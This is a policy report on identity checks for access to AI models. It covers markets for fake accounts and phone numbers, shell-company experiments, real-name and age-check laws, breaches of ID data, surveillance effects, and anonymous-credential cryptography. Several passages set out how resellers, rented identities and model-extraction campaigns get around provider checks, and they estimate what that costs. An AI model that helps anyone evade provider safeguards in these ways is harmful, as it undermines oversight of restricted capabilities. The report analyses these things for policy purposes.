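Anthropic refuses internet numbers, which should push its price towards the upper end. But even the Japanese price is less than a month of almost any AI subscription. Requiring a phone number can slow down somebody who needs thousands of accounts, but it won't stop anyone who needs only one.

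Sellers also offer ready-made accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) found one shop that listed accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini Pro, Grok and the programming tool Cursor, and another that offered Amazon cloud accounts for $30 to $70. A Chinese-language shop listed TikTok accounts at about $3.20 each and advertised some as already verified under a real name. DomainTools recorded what the shops advertised, so some of these accounts may not exist or work. None of the listings offered access to a restricted model like Mythos. Accounts with that access are much rarer and would presumably cost much more.

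### Thousands of requests for an untraceable company

A business check is only as reliable as the company register it uses. Under international rules, firms that set up companies for clients must identify the real owners. In an experiment known as Global Shell Games, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they emailed 7,466 requests to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. They asked to set up a confidential company and what identity documents they would have to provide.

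Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for certified documents, including 22% that asked for no documents at all. Counting firms that never answered, 8.4% of requests led to an offer to provide a company without asking the customer for identification. A customer would have to approach about 12 firms, on average, to get such an offer. The team didn't buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later.

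Obvious warning signs made little difference. Outside the United States, a customer who worked in government procurement in a country with high corruption had to approach 11.3 firms, compared with 11.5 for a low-risk customer. But a customer whose profile suggested a link to terrorism had to approach 18.5. When the researchers offered to pay extra to avoid the rules, firms demanded certified documents less often. Telling American firms that the tax authority enforced the rules raised the number of approaches needed from 9.5 to 13.2.

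Firms in countries with better laws didn't reliably do better checks. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms with their countries' official grades for three relevant rules. The grades for two of the rules explained almost none of the difference between firms, and the grades for the third explained less than 4%. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

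The experiment's results apply only partly to AI. A customer rejected by one company-formation firm could try thousands of others, but only a few companies make the best AI models, and Anthropic's staff can share information about an applicant in a way that 3,773 separate firms can't. The results apply more closely to cloud platforms and other middlemen, because a rule that depends on all of them will be only as strict as the most careless one.

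An untraceable company can have a genuine registration number, so it could pass a check that only compares its details with official records. Anthropic says MiniMax ran its reseller through a shell company. Several countries have tightened their rules on company ownership since the experiment, so the same emails might succeed less often today.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007, South Korea required people to verify their identity before posting on large websites. Websites with more than 100,000 visitors a day eventually had to check names against resident registration numbers (Index on Censorship, 2011). The government hoped that people who could be traced would stop posting libel and abuse.

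The effect on comments was modest. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* reports that the number of comments on Daum, a leading portal, clearly fell in the short term. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total to 13.0% in the first year. *Identifying the Problem* (2009) describes the rule as relatively ineffective against libel.

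Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti found that the rule had a larger effect on language, with swearing and other abusive expressions falling by as much as 30% overall. People who had posted only one or two comments changed the most, while the heaviest users hardly changed. If that pattern holds elsewhere, traceability mainly deters people who were not very committed.

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two sites run by the same company in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. Inside Privacy noted that the country's real-name law had made the breach worse. Such a breach also weakens later checks, because a site that asks only for a name and a matching number can't tell the owner from a thief who has both. Requiring a live selfie as well would make the stolen numbers less useful.

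South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule in August 2012. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that the judges said the rule discouraged dissent by making people fear punishment. The court also found that illegal posts had not fallen meaningfully and that users had moved to foreign websites. In 2021, the court ended a similar rule for election periods, according to *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021).

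Korean commenters wrote in public, where victims could see insults and complain. Normally only the provider sees the prompts sent to an AI model, so requiring a real name deters misuse only if the provider monitors them. Korean users' move to foreign sites is a closer parallel. Someone who doesn't want to give OpenAI a passport can download a Chinese model, much as a Korean commenter could open a YouTube account.

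### The UK's age checks

On July 25, 2025, the United Kingdom began requiring pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. Proton VPN said that its UK sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% within hours. Ofcom, the regulator, later estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the change to a peak of over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Ofcom's estimates are more useful than Proton's figure because a large percentage increase in one company's sign-ups can come from a small base.

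Traffic to the sites fell at the same time. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that Pornhub's average daily visits from the UK dropped from 3.2 million in July to 2 million in the first nine days of August. Some of those visitors gave up, some turned on a VPN, after which Similarweb would have counted them in another country, and some went to sites that ignored the law. Nobody has cleanly separated the three groups, but the Washington Post looked at the 90 most popular pornography sites in the UK and found that the 14 without age checks had gained visitors, while those that complied had lost them.

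A VPN worked so well here because the sites only had to check visitors who appeared to be in the UK. Anthropic asks for ID before it opens a security tier wherever the applicant is, so changing countries doesn't remove the check. For AI access, the closer equivalent of using a VPN is going through a reseller, and the closer equivalent of visiting a non-compliant site is using another company's model. The people who avoided the age checks weren't especially determined. Many were probably adults who could have passed but didn't want to show a face or an ID. If hundreds of thousands of ordinary people will install software to avoid a check, a provider shouldn't assume that everyone who avoids its own check has something to hide.

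### Whether it is enough to raise the cost

Defenders of identity checks often reply that a check doesn't have to be perfect, because making each account more expensive may make abuse unprofitable. The phone market gives this argument some support, since the same fake account costs about 19 times as much with a Japanese phone number as with an American one.

Whether a higher price matters depends on how many accounts someone needs and how much each is worth. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials at an AI video company in one month, from 251 internet addresses. The table shows estimates of what identities would have cost in that case and in some of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported. The first two prices are the Cambridge averages, and $100 is an invented price for renting a real person's identity.

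| Activity | Accounts | At $0.26 each | At $4.93 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person who wants help with an attack | 1 | $0.26 | $4.93 | $100 |
| Zhipu's ten-day extraction of Claude's reasoning | 273 | $71 | $1,350 | $27,300 |
| The three campaigns Anthropic reported in February | 24,000 | $6,240 | $118,000 | $2.4 million |
| The free-trial sign-ups, if every attempt needed an identity | 105,000 | $27,300 | $518,000 | $10.5 million |

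A free trial may be worth only a few dollars, so having to buy a $4.93 phone number could make abusing one pointless. But $100 is a trivial expense for a criminal who hopes to extort a company, as is $27,300 for an AI developer like Zhipu. The February campaigns fall between these cases. The three companies together could have afforded $2.4 million, but the expense would have given them a reason to use fewer accounts, and Anthropic might have noticed the heavier use of each one.

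Resellers would mostly respond to a higher cost by raising prices. In the earlier example, a $200 subscription gave $2,000 worth of use, which the reseller sold at 14 cents on the dollar. Adding $100 for an identity raises the cost to 15 cents, so the reseller would lose money at the old price even if the account lasted all month. But it could charge 20 cents and still be far cheaper than Anthropic. Even a $1,000 identity would raise the cost to only 60 cents. Some customers would leave, probably students and hobbyists before companies with large budgets.

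To deter resellers, an identity check also has to make them pay repeatedly. If a provider bans an account but lets the same person verify another, the reseller can pay for one identity and use it for years. Banning the person forces the reseller to find somebody new each time, although someone banned from Claude can still verify accounts at OpenAI and Google. SIM sellers already reuse cards across platforms. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, says one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so sellers recover its cost from the popular ones and profit from the rest.

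Some evidence also suggests that buyers with a specific purpose will pay more. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price of a fake account rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers think influence campaigns were buying local numbers. Their data can't show how many buyers dropped out as prices rose, or how much higher prices reduce abuse.

Money helps less with requirements that take time to meet. Anthropic asks some Red Team applicants for a year-old business registration, which is harder to get overnight than a phone number. But sellers also offer older accounts. One shop that DomainTools surveyed charged $9 for a new Twitter account and $20 for an old one.

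## What do identity checks cost honest users?

A reseller that passes an identity check with a rented identity risks very little, because the passport and face belong to somebody else, but an honest user has to hand over their own. Honest users may also have their names attached to their prompts and avoid some questions as a result. Some may be wrongly rejected, or give up partway and go to another company. Thefts of identity documents are well documented, but hardly anyone has studied how an ID check changes what people ask an AI model.

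### Who holds the documents, and for how long

Anthropic is the data controller for its checks, so it decides how the data is used and how long its contractor, Persona, keeps the IDs and selfies. Anthropic says its contracts allow Persona to use them only for verification and fraud prevention, and it promises not to train its own models on them. In the version of its July 2026 privacy policy that ConductAtlas recorded, Anthropic lists verification data among the data it uses to run accounts, prevent fraud and investigate security problems, but not among the data it uses for training.

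Anthropic's promise about training covers only its own models. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which could include improving its own software. The promise also doesn't help users whose licences are stolen.

The risk of theft depends more on how long Persona keeps the documents, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a retention period. The Miami Herald reported that when TechCrunch asked, a spokesperson did not say when the data is deleted. Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, says it deletes images immediately after processing them, so quick deletion is evidently possible with Persona. Anthropic has some reason to keep IDs longer, because its staff may need to see them again if a user appeals.

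OpenAI's current help page names neither a contractor nor a retention period. Developers who went through the check in 2025 dealt with Persona, and a user in the forum thread *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* quoted the consent text. In it, Persona promised to destroy face scans when the check was complete or within three years of the user's last contact with Persona, depending on its client's instructions. The quoted passage covers only face scans, so it doesn't support the user's assumption that Persona would keep the ID itself indefinitely. The user also linked to Persona's technical documentation, which describes how a client can retrieve the details of an ID after the check, so a company can view the documents without storing them itself.

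The missing retention period has led to a lawsuit. Illinois requires companies that collect face scans to tell people in writing how long they will keep the data and when they will destroy it. A proposed class action accuses Anthropic of not doing this (Hanson, 2026, *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures*). The plaintiff, José Enrique Ortiz Colón, says he had to upload his driver's licence to get back into his Claude account, according to the Russian trade site Sostav, citing a MediaPost report. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so the case could be expensive if many Illinois users join it. The suit concerns what Anthropic told its users, and nobody appears to have alleged that a face scan leaked.

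### Thefts of identity documents

The best-known recent theft of IDs involved Discord, a chat service that had used an outside company to review users' appeals against decisions about their age. Some of these users had sent in photos of their IDs. In October 2025, Discord reported in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that an intruder seeking a ransom had got into the support system and might have seen the IDs of about 70,000 users. Discord named the contractor as 5CA, which denied that its own systems had been hacked, according to Stahie (2025), in *Discord Data Breach*. The people most exposed were those who had disputed a decision. Letting users appeal to a person makes an AI provider's identity check fairer, but it also gives support staff, and anyone who breaks into their accounts, access to the documents.

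Discord tried Persona for age checks in early 2026 and dropped it after users complained. Fortune (2026) reported that the test covered a small number of users and that their information could be stored for up to seven days. During the controversy, security researchers found that Persona had left readable source code on a public test site. The Rage reported that the researchers also found an internet address containing "openai-watchlistdb", which appeared to handle identity checks for OpenAI.

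The Persona case, often mentioned alongside Discord's, doesn't seem to have exposed anyone's documents. Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), wrote in *Post-incident review* that the site held no customer data and that browsers already download the same code in compressed form. An engineer had created the site on February 4, and Persona took it down on February 16, less than half an hour after its security team heard of the researchers' findings. This is the company's own account, though the company admits its security policies were unclear and agrees with the researchers' central finding. The code did show how much Persona can check. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) puts the total at 269 possible checks, and Persona replied that no client uses all of them.

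A much larger theft came to light in September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found a criminal service called Nexus selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licences. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, searched for friends and relatives with their permission and found licences for nine of them. Each had been travelling on or very near the date stamped on the scan, and several had rented cars from Hertz. Krebs and his mother had handed over their licences together at a Hertz counter, and their scans were stamped seconds apart. These details pointed to IDScan.net, which scans licences for Hertz and many other businesses. The FBI opened an investigation, and people filed at least four class actions within days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan*. IDScan.net said it was investigating. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI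 is known to use the company.

Users also can't easily check whether a company has deleted their documents as promised. In July 2025, Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they date, confirmed that intruders had taken about 13,000 selfies and ID photos that users had submitted for verification. Tea had promised in its privacy policy to delete such photos as soon as it finished the check.

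| Case | What outsiders could obtain | People affected | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, July 2025 | Selfies and IDs submitted for verification | About 13,000 images | Old storage that the company had kept |
| Discord, October 2025 | ID photos from appeals about age | About 70,000 | Outside customer support |
| Persona, February 2026 | Readable website code | None known | A public test site |
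| IDScan.net, September 2026 (suspected source) | Scans of driver's licences | Up to about 153 million | Still under investigation |

Anthropic presents Persona's custody of the documents as a protection, and to some extent it is, because a thief would have to break into both companies to get a user's passport and prompts. But a verification company that serves many clients is an attractive target, and the user can't choose a different one. Stolen identity scans are also harder to replace than a card number, which a bank can reissue within days. A theft of identity data can weaken later identity checks too, as it did in South Korea. Larry Baldwin, a security researcher whose licence was on Nexus, told Krebs that the scans were especially dangerous for people in hiding, such as those who have fled domestic violence, because they can't change their faces enough to fool image-matching software.

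### A name attached to a history of prompts

Police can often trace a suspicious prompt to a name through an internet company or a bank, so an ID check mainly saves them a step. It makes a bigger difference when the search starts with a name. Suppose a government wants to know everything that Maria Silva, a journalist, has asked Claude. If her account is under a nickname and an old email address, Anthropic may have no reliable way to find it, or may find several people called Maria Silva. An ID check would link her account to a date of birth and a document number, which together identify one person. This matters less to a customer who pays with their own card and signs in with a work email, because the provider already has their name.

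AI companies keep user records for different lengths of time. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows it to train on them, according to its summary of changes to its privacy policy. When its systems flag a conversation as harmful, Anthropic separates the text from the user's identity before using it to train safety software, but may reconnect the two to enforce its rules. OpenAI may keep its API logs beyond the usual 30 days to comply with the law or protect people from harm.

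OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of government requests. OpenAI reported 71 in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025, and the figures on its *Trust & transparency* page add up to 794 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported far fewer. It received none in the first half of 2025, then 22 demands for data in the second half, plus seven requests to preserve data while an agency obtained legal authority.

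| Provider and period | Requests for account details | Requests for prompts or answers | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data for 62 of 75 requests for prompts or answers, covering 84 accounts, and for 146 of 224 requests for account details. Anthropic provided data for both requests it received for content but only seven of 20 for account details. The reports don't explain the difference. A company may have challenged a request or found no matching account.

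Any one user is very unlikely to be the subject of a request, because these companies serve hundreds of millions of people. But requests to OpenAI have increased roughly elevenfold in 18 months. Identity checks may not have contributed to the increase, since more people were using ChatGPT and police were probably learning that chat logs exist. The reports don't separate verified accounts from others or show whether anyone asked for an ID document.

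They also leave out some requests. US law lets companies report secret national security demands only in broad ranges, and OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249. Parties to civil cases, such as a dispute between an employee and a company, can also subpoena user data. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for these subpoenas and says that, where the law allows, it will notify the user before disclosing anything.

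Anthropic describes its disclosure rules in slightly different ways. Its page about identity checks mentions only valid legal process, while its policy on government requests adds an exception for emergencies that threaten imminent physical harm or death. OpenAI has a similar policy. But Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also lets it share personal data with authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to address illegal activity or enforce its terms. The previous version already allowed some voluntary disclosure. Anthropic may well follow the narrower rule for IDs, but its privacy policy allows broader disclosure.

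### Questions people might stop asking

People may avoid asking a question because they think somebody is watching, even if nobody would read it. Most research on this effect concerns government surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the US National Security Agency. Visits fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on how the drop is measured. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier had probably increased visits to these articles, which may explain part of the drop.

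In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller change. They tracked Google searches for 282 terms over the same period, after asking people which ones they thought might get them into trouble. Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by a few percent. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms.

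An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the news. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes and asked whether they would respond to it. The reminder made some participants less willing to speak when they thought most people disagreed with them, but it didn't silence people generally. In a 2013 PEN America survey of 520 American writers, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance, though writers who answer such a survey may worry about it more than most.

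None of these studies involved an ID check. South Korea's real-name rule did, but it applied to public comments. Someone writing a private prompt has less reason to fear embarrassment than someone commenting publicly, but perhaps more reason to fear a leak.

The closest evidence on conversations with a computer is *It's Only a Computer* (Gale Lucas and colleagues, 2014), in which volunteers answered health questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed software was running the interviewer were less afraid to reveal things about themselves, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person was controlling it. People may therefore value chatbots partly because they feel nobody is listening, and having to show a passport could weaken that feeling. The experiment didn't test the effect of identity checks, though, because it varied who the volunteers thought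 was listening, not whether they had given their names.

No published study appears to measure whether people ask an AI model different questions after they verify their identity. If some of Anthropic's "routine" checks fall on users at random, the company could measure this by comparing the topics those users asked about before and after the check with the topics of users it didn't check. It would have to do this without making people feel even more watched. The Wikipedia and Google results make an effect plausible, but a government secretly watching everybody is a very different threat from a company openly asking for a licence, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

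### People who can't pass

The World Bank has recently estimated that roughly 800 to 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Many are children or have no internet access, so only a fraction would use ChatGPT or Claude even without identity checks. The share is much lower in rich countries. Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer estimated in *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (2024) that slightly more than 1% of adult US citizens, about 2.6 million people, had no government photo ID.

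Having an ID isn't always enough. Both companies refuse temporary paper licences, so someone waiting for a replacement card may be unable to verify for weeks. OpenAI accepts only documents from countries on its list. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, someone asked whether a Russian ID would work, and another user could only suggest trying it. Persona's software apparently had a category for Russian internal passports, which suggests that a Russian engineer who has moved to Berlin could use one, but OpenAI doesn't offer its API in Russia, which suggests the opposite.

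Other people have an acceptable document and fail anyway. In the US government's test of complete products, even the most lenient product refused about a tenth of genuine users. Users' complaints give some idea of how this happens. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a subscriber to ChatGPT's expensive Pro plan had photographed an ID on a screen without realising that OpenAI required the physical card. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a user whose licence photo was blurry tried again and kept getting the same expired link. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user passed Persona's check in August 2025, still didn't get access and turned to OpenAI's competitors. People rarely post when a check works, so the complaints can't show how common these problems are.

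A mistake does more harm when the user can't correct it. OpenAI's current rules let users retry or appeal only if the notice they receive offers it, though some users have understood the company to allow no second attempt at all. OpenAI also says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details about a decision. Secrecy makes some sense for suspected forgers, who could use an explanation to improve their next attempt, but one sentence of advice would have been enough to help the person who photographed a screen.

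Anthropic allows several attempts and then lets the user contact its staff, but failing its check can have worse consequences than failing OpenAI's. Someone who fails OpenAI's check keeps the access they had before, while Ortiz Colón says he couldn't use his Claude account at all until he uploaded his licence.

Anthropic's published figures on account bans are a rough guide to how often it admits a mistake. It reports that in the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Reversals therefore equaled about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The true error rate could be well above 0.4%, because many people don't appeal. It could also be far below 11%, because most owners of fake accounts don't appeal either. These figures cover every kind of ban, and Anthropic doesn't say how many followed an identity check.

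### Complaints and lost customers

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 annoyed many Claude users. Much of the criticism was about Persona, which Discord had just dropped, and about Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund has invested in Persona. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which supplies surveillance technology to the US government. Persona said it didn't work with federal agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* describes a second round of complaints in June, when Anthropic announced the change to its privacy policy.

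Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted that some users might move to other services. No public usage data seem to confirm or refute this. Anthropic hasn't said how many people abandon a check, and its total number of users would be a poor way to estimate this. If Anthropic asked 1% of users for an ID and a fifth of them left, the total would fall by only 0.2%, which a growing company would make up within days.

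Age checks on pornography sites have produced clearer data. David Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in US states that had passed laws requiring these checks with an estimate of what would have happened without the laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. The UK's experience was similar. AI companies would probably lose a smaller share of users, because an adult who wants to watch pornography can find a close substitute in seconds, while a programmer who has built a product on Claude would need longer to switch and a security researcher who needs Mythos may have no alternative.

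Anthropic's main reply to the complaints was that the checks would affect few people. In April a spokesperson told Business Insider that they applied to "a small number of cases" in which the company saw signs of fraud or abuse. In June the company again referred to a small subset of users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The reply is plausible, since most Claude users have probably never seen an ID prompt. But Anthropic hasn't given a number, and even one in a thousand of 200 million users would be 200,000 people, nearly three times as many as in the Discord case.

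The reply leaves out Anthropic's routine checks and the people who apply for its security tiers. Companies can also screen people who never upload a document. According to a Persona case study quoted by the researchers who found Persona's exposed code, OpenAI screens millions of people a month, more than 99% of them automatically. This screening takes none of the users' time, but they may not know it has happened.

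### Checking everyone or only applicants

In the earlier example, 100,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users wanted a gated capability. Suppose this many new people come every year, and the provider can check either all 10 million or only the applicants. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a breach that exposes every document held at the time. The breach rate is invented, while the 10.5% error rate comes from the most lenient product in the US government's test.

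| | Everyone | Applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users wrongly refused each year | 1.05 million | 10,500 |
| Documents held if kept for three years | 30 million | 300,000 |
| Documents held if kept for seven days | 192,000 | 1,900 |
| Average number exposed each year, kept for three years | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Average number exposed each year, kept for seven days | 1,900 | 19 |

Checking only applicants reduces each number a hundredfold. Deleting documents after a week instead of three years reduces the exposure by a factor of about 156, and a provider can do both. But quick deletion helps only against a thief who copies the records once. The sellers of the 153 million licences claimed they had been copying new records for over a year. Someone who did that to the chatbot's contractor would get 10 million documents in a year if the provider checked everyone and 100,000 if it checked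 only applicants, however quickly the contractor deleted them.

A security tester who applies for Mythos gets access to a powerful hacking model in return for showing ID, usually works under their own name and has agreed to monitoring. Most of the other 9.9 million users would gain nothing new by showing ID. They are also more likely to ask the chatbot about an illness or a divorce, so any self-censorship would probably do more harm among them. However, a stolen list of people allowed to use Mythos would be much more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than a random list of chatbot users, so applicants' records need better protection, even though there are far fewer of them.

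Honest users can also suffer because a provider hasn't checked them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June 2026 because it had no immediate way to verify its users, as Techzine reported. But American customers could still use its older models during the 19-day withdrawal, so it was probably less of a burden than making almost all of Fable's users hand over passports in advance.

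## Can people prove they are eligible without revealing who they are?

An AI provider often needs to know only one fact about a user, such as whether they are over 18 or whether it has banned them before. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on ways to prove such a fact without revealing anything else. In these designs, an issuer, such as a government or a verification company, checks the person once and gives them an anonymous credential. The AI provider later sees only proof that the person passed the check.

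Anthropic's arrangement with Persona differs from an anonymous credential system, despite looking similar, because Anthropic knows which account passed and can open the records. With an anonymous credential, Anthropic couldn't match a passport to an account even if Persona handed over everything it had.

### How an issuer can sign what it can't see

The oldest method is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented for electronic cash. An issuer that signs a token in the ordinary way can recognise it when someone spends it. With a blind signature, the user disguises the token before the issuer signs it and removes the disguise afterwards. The signature remains valid, but the issuer can't recognise the token.

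Small numbers can show how this works. All the arithmetic is "mod 33", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer publishes n = 33 and e = 3 so that anyone can check its signatures, and keeps d = 7 secret.

1. The user picks a token, 5, and a secret blinding factor, 2.
2. The user computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks the user's passport, computes 7⁷ mod 33 = 28 and returns 28.
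4. The user divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
5. The user shows 5 and 14 to the AI provider, which computes 14³ mod 33 = 5 and accepts the token.

Step 4 works because the issuer's secret power turns 2³ back into 2, which the user can then divide out. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the provider only 5 and 14. Comparing these numbers doesn't let them link the token to the user, because a different user with token 10 and blinding factor 16 would also have sent the issuer a 7.

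Real systems use a value of n with more than 600 digits, since anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7. They also sign a hash of the token, a scrambled version that nobody can reverse. Without hashing, a forger could choose 2 as a signature, cube it and present 8 as a signed token. To stop people from using a token twice, the provider keeps a list of those it has already seen.

### From tokens to credentials

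Privacy Pass, the best-known system of this kind, began in 2018 as a way to spare Tor users Cloudflare's "prove you are human" puzzles. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), Kagi now uses it for private web searches and Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind some of Apple's AI features. So anonymous access to an AI service already exists on a large scale. However, Apple only has to check that a request comes from a legitimate user, which is much easier than determining whether someone should have a hacking model.

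A simple token shows only that its holder passed the check. An anonymous credential can also contain attributes, such as a date of birth or nationality, and let the holder reveal just one of them. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable in June 2026, a credential that proved only American citizenship could have let Anthropic keep serving citizens without learning their names.

Someone who reveals only one attribute isn't anonymous if their credential carries the same signature each time, because websites can use the signature to recognise them. To prevent this, the issuer can provide a batch of single-use copies, each with a different signature. But *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) points out that an issuer that cooperates with a website can still recognise the copies it issued.

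A zero-knowledge proof lets a user convince a checker that a statement is true without showing the evidence. In a simple version, the user commits to a random number, the checker replies with a challenge, and the user combines the random number, the challenge and a secret into an answer. The random number hides the secret from the checker, and someone who doesn't know the secret can answer correctly only by luck. A scheme called Longfellow uses more elaborate proofs to show that a phone holds a genuine, unexpired identity document. Porcelli reports that this takes less than a second.

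Enforcing usage limits requires one more tool, the one-time tag. Suppose a provider allows each person ten requests a day. For each request, the user's software combines the credential's secret with the date and a number from 1 to 10 to make a tag that looks random, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that it followed this rule. The provider can't tell from the tags who made them, but an eleventh request has to repeat a tag, so the provider refuses it.

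Alibaba's campaign against Claude averaged about 1.6 million requests a day. If each person, rather than each account, were limited to 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed credentials belonging to about 16,400 people. But programmers who use coding agents would need a way to exceed that limit.

### Anonymous credits for AI requests

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose letting people pay for an AI model without the provider being able to link their requests to their identity or to each other. (Vitalik Buterin is a founder of the Ethereum blockchain.) A user deposits money in a program on a blockchain and gets numbered tickets. Each request uses one ticket and sets aside the most that the request could cost. The provider refunds the unused part afterwards. To use ticket i, where the first ticket is number 0, the user proves in zero knowledge that

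(i + 1)·C_max ≤ D + R

where C_max is the maximum cost of a request, D is the deposit and R is the total of all refunds so far. Suppose someone deposits $100 and each request sets aside 50 cents but costs only 20. The deposit alone covers 200 requests, and the refunds raise the total to 498.

Anyone who uses the same ticket for two different requests exposes their secret key. The proposal does this with a straight line. With every request, the user reveals one point on the line

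y = k + a·x

where k is the user's secret key, a depends on the key and the ticket, and x is calculated from the prompt. If k is 7 and a is 4, a prompt with x = 3 gives y = 19. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so this doesn't reveal the key. A second prompt on the same ticket, with x = 5, gives y = 27. Two points fix the line, so anyone can calculate that k is 7 and take the cheater's deposit. Older forms of electronic cash already exposed people who spent a coin twice while keeping honest payers anonymous, as *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) notes.

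The user also puts down a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a prompt breaks its rules. The provider can't keep this money, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. But a wrongly accused user may have to give up their anonymity to complain, and a well-funded criminal may not mind losing the deposit.

The proposal doesn't fully protect anonymity, because the first deposit is public. According to a reply to *ZK API Usage Credits*, observers can often trace the deposit through a cryptocurrency exchange that knows the customer's name. They would then know that the person uses a private AI service, but not what the person asks. One team has built a demonstration, but it leaves out the anonymous rate limits and penalties.

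### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to help websites keep out large numbers of fake accounts. Their design requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential and that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can link these pseudonyms to each other or to the holder's name, even if the services and the issuer cooperate.

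An AI provider could use pseudonyms derived from a credential to enforce bans. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym at Anthropic, so Anthropic could recognise a banned user who came back. OpenAI would see a different pseudonym for that user, so a ban at one company would not carry over to the other.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no government or company controls who counts as a person. This weakens bans, because someone can get one credential from each issuer. If Anthropic accepted five issuers, a banned user could return four times, which is still far fewer times than they could by creating new email addresses.

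The largest system of this kind is World ID, which scans people's irises. It has verified nearly 18 million people, according to EMARKETER's *Biometric agent verification solution raises trust questions over OpenAI link*. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded the company behind World ID, and critics worry about one person having so much influence over both identity and AI. Adler and colleagues didn't assess whether World ID meets their two requirements.

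### The European identity wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can prove facts from them. Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, said at the start of December that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* put Italy, France and Finland ahead in September, while Sweden planned to release its wallet in 2028 at the earliest.

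The first wallets may not be very anonymous. The European Commission has published specifications for zero-knowledge proofs, but Porcelli found that the model app for national wallets doesn't turn them on. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported that digital rights groups warned the system could make Europeans easier to track.

The wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each website, but the current design lets users delete a pseudonym and get another, so a website couldn't rely on pseudonyms to keep banned users out. Porcelli notes that the designers consider a limit on pseudonyms necessary in the long run.

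A company has to register before it can request anything from a wallet. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check the wallet and hand out blind-signed tokens, which any website could accept without registering. The EU's separate age-verification app works similarly, and the Commission has urged member states to make it available by the end of 2026.

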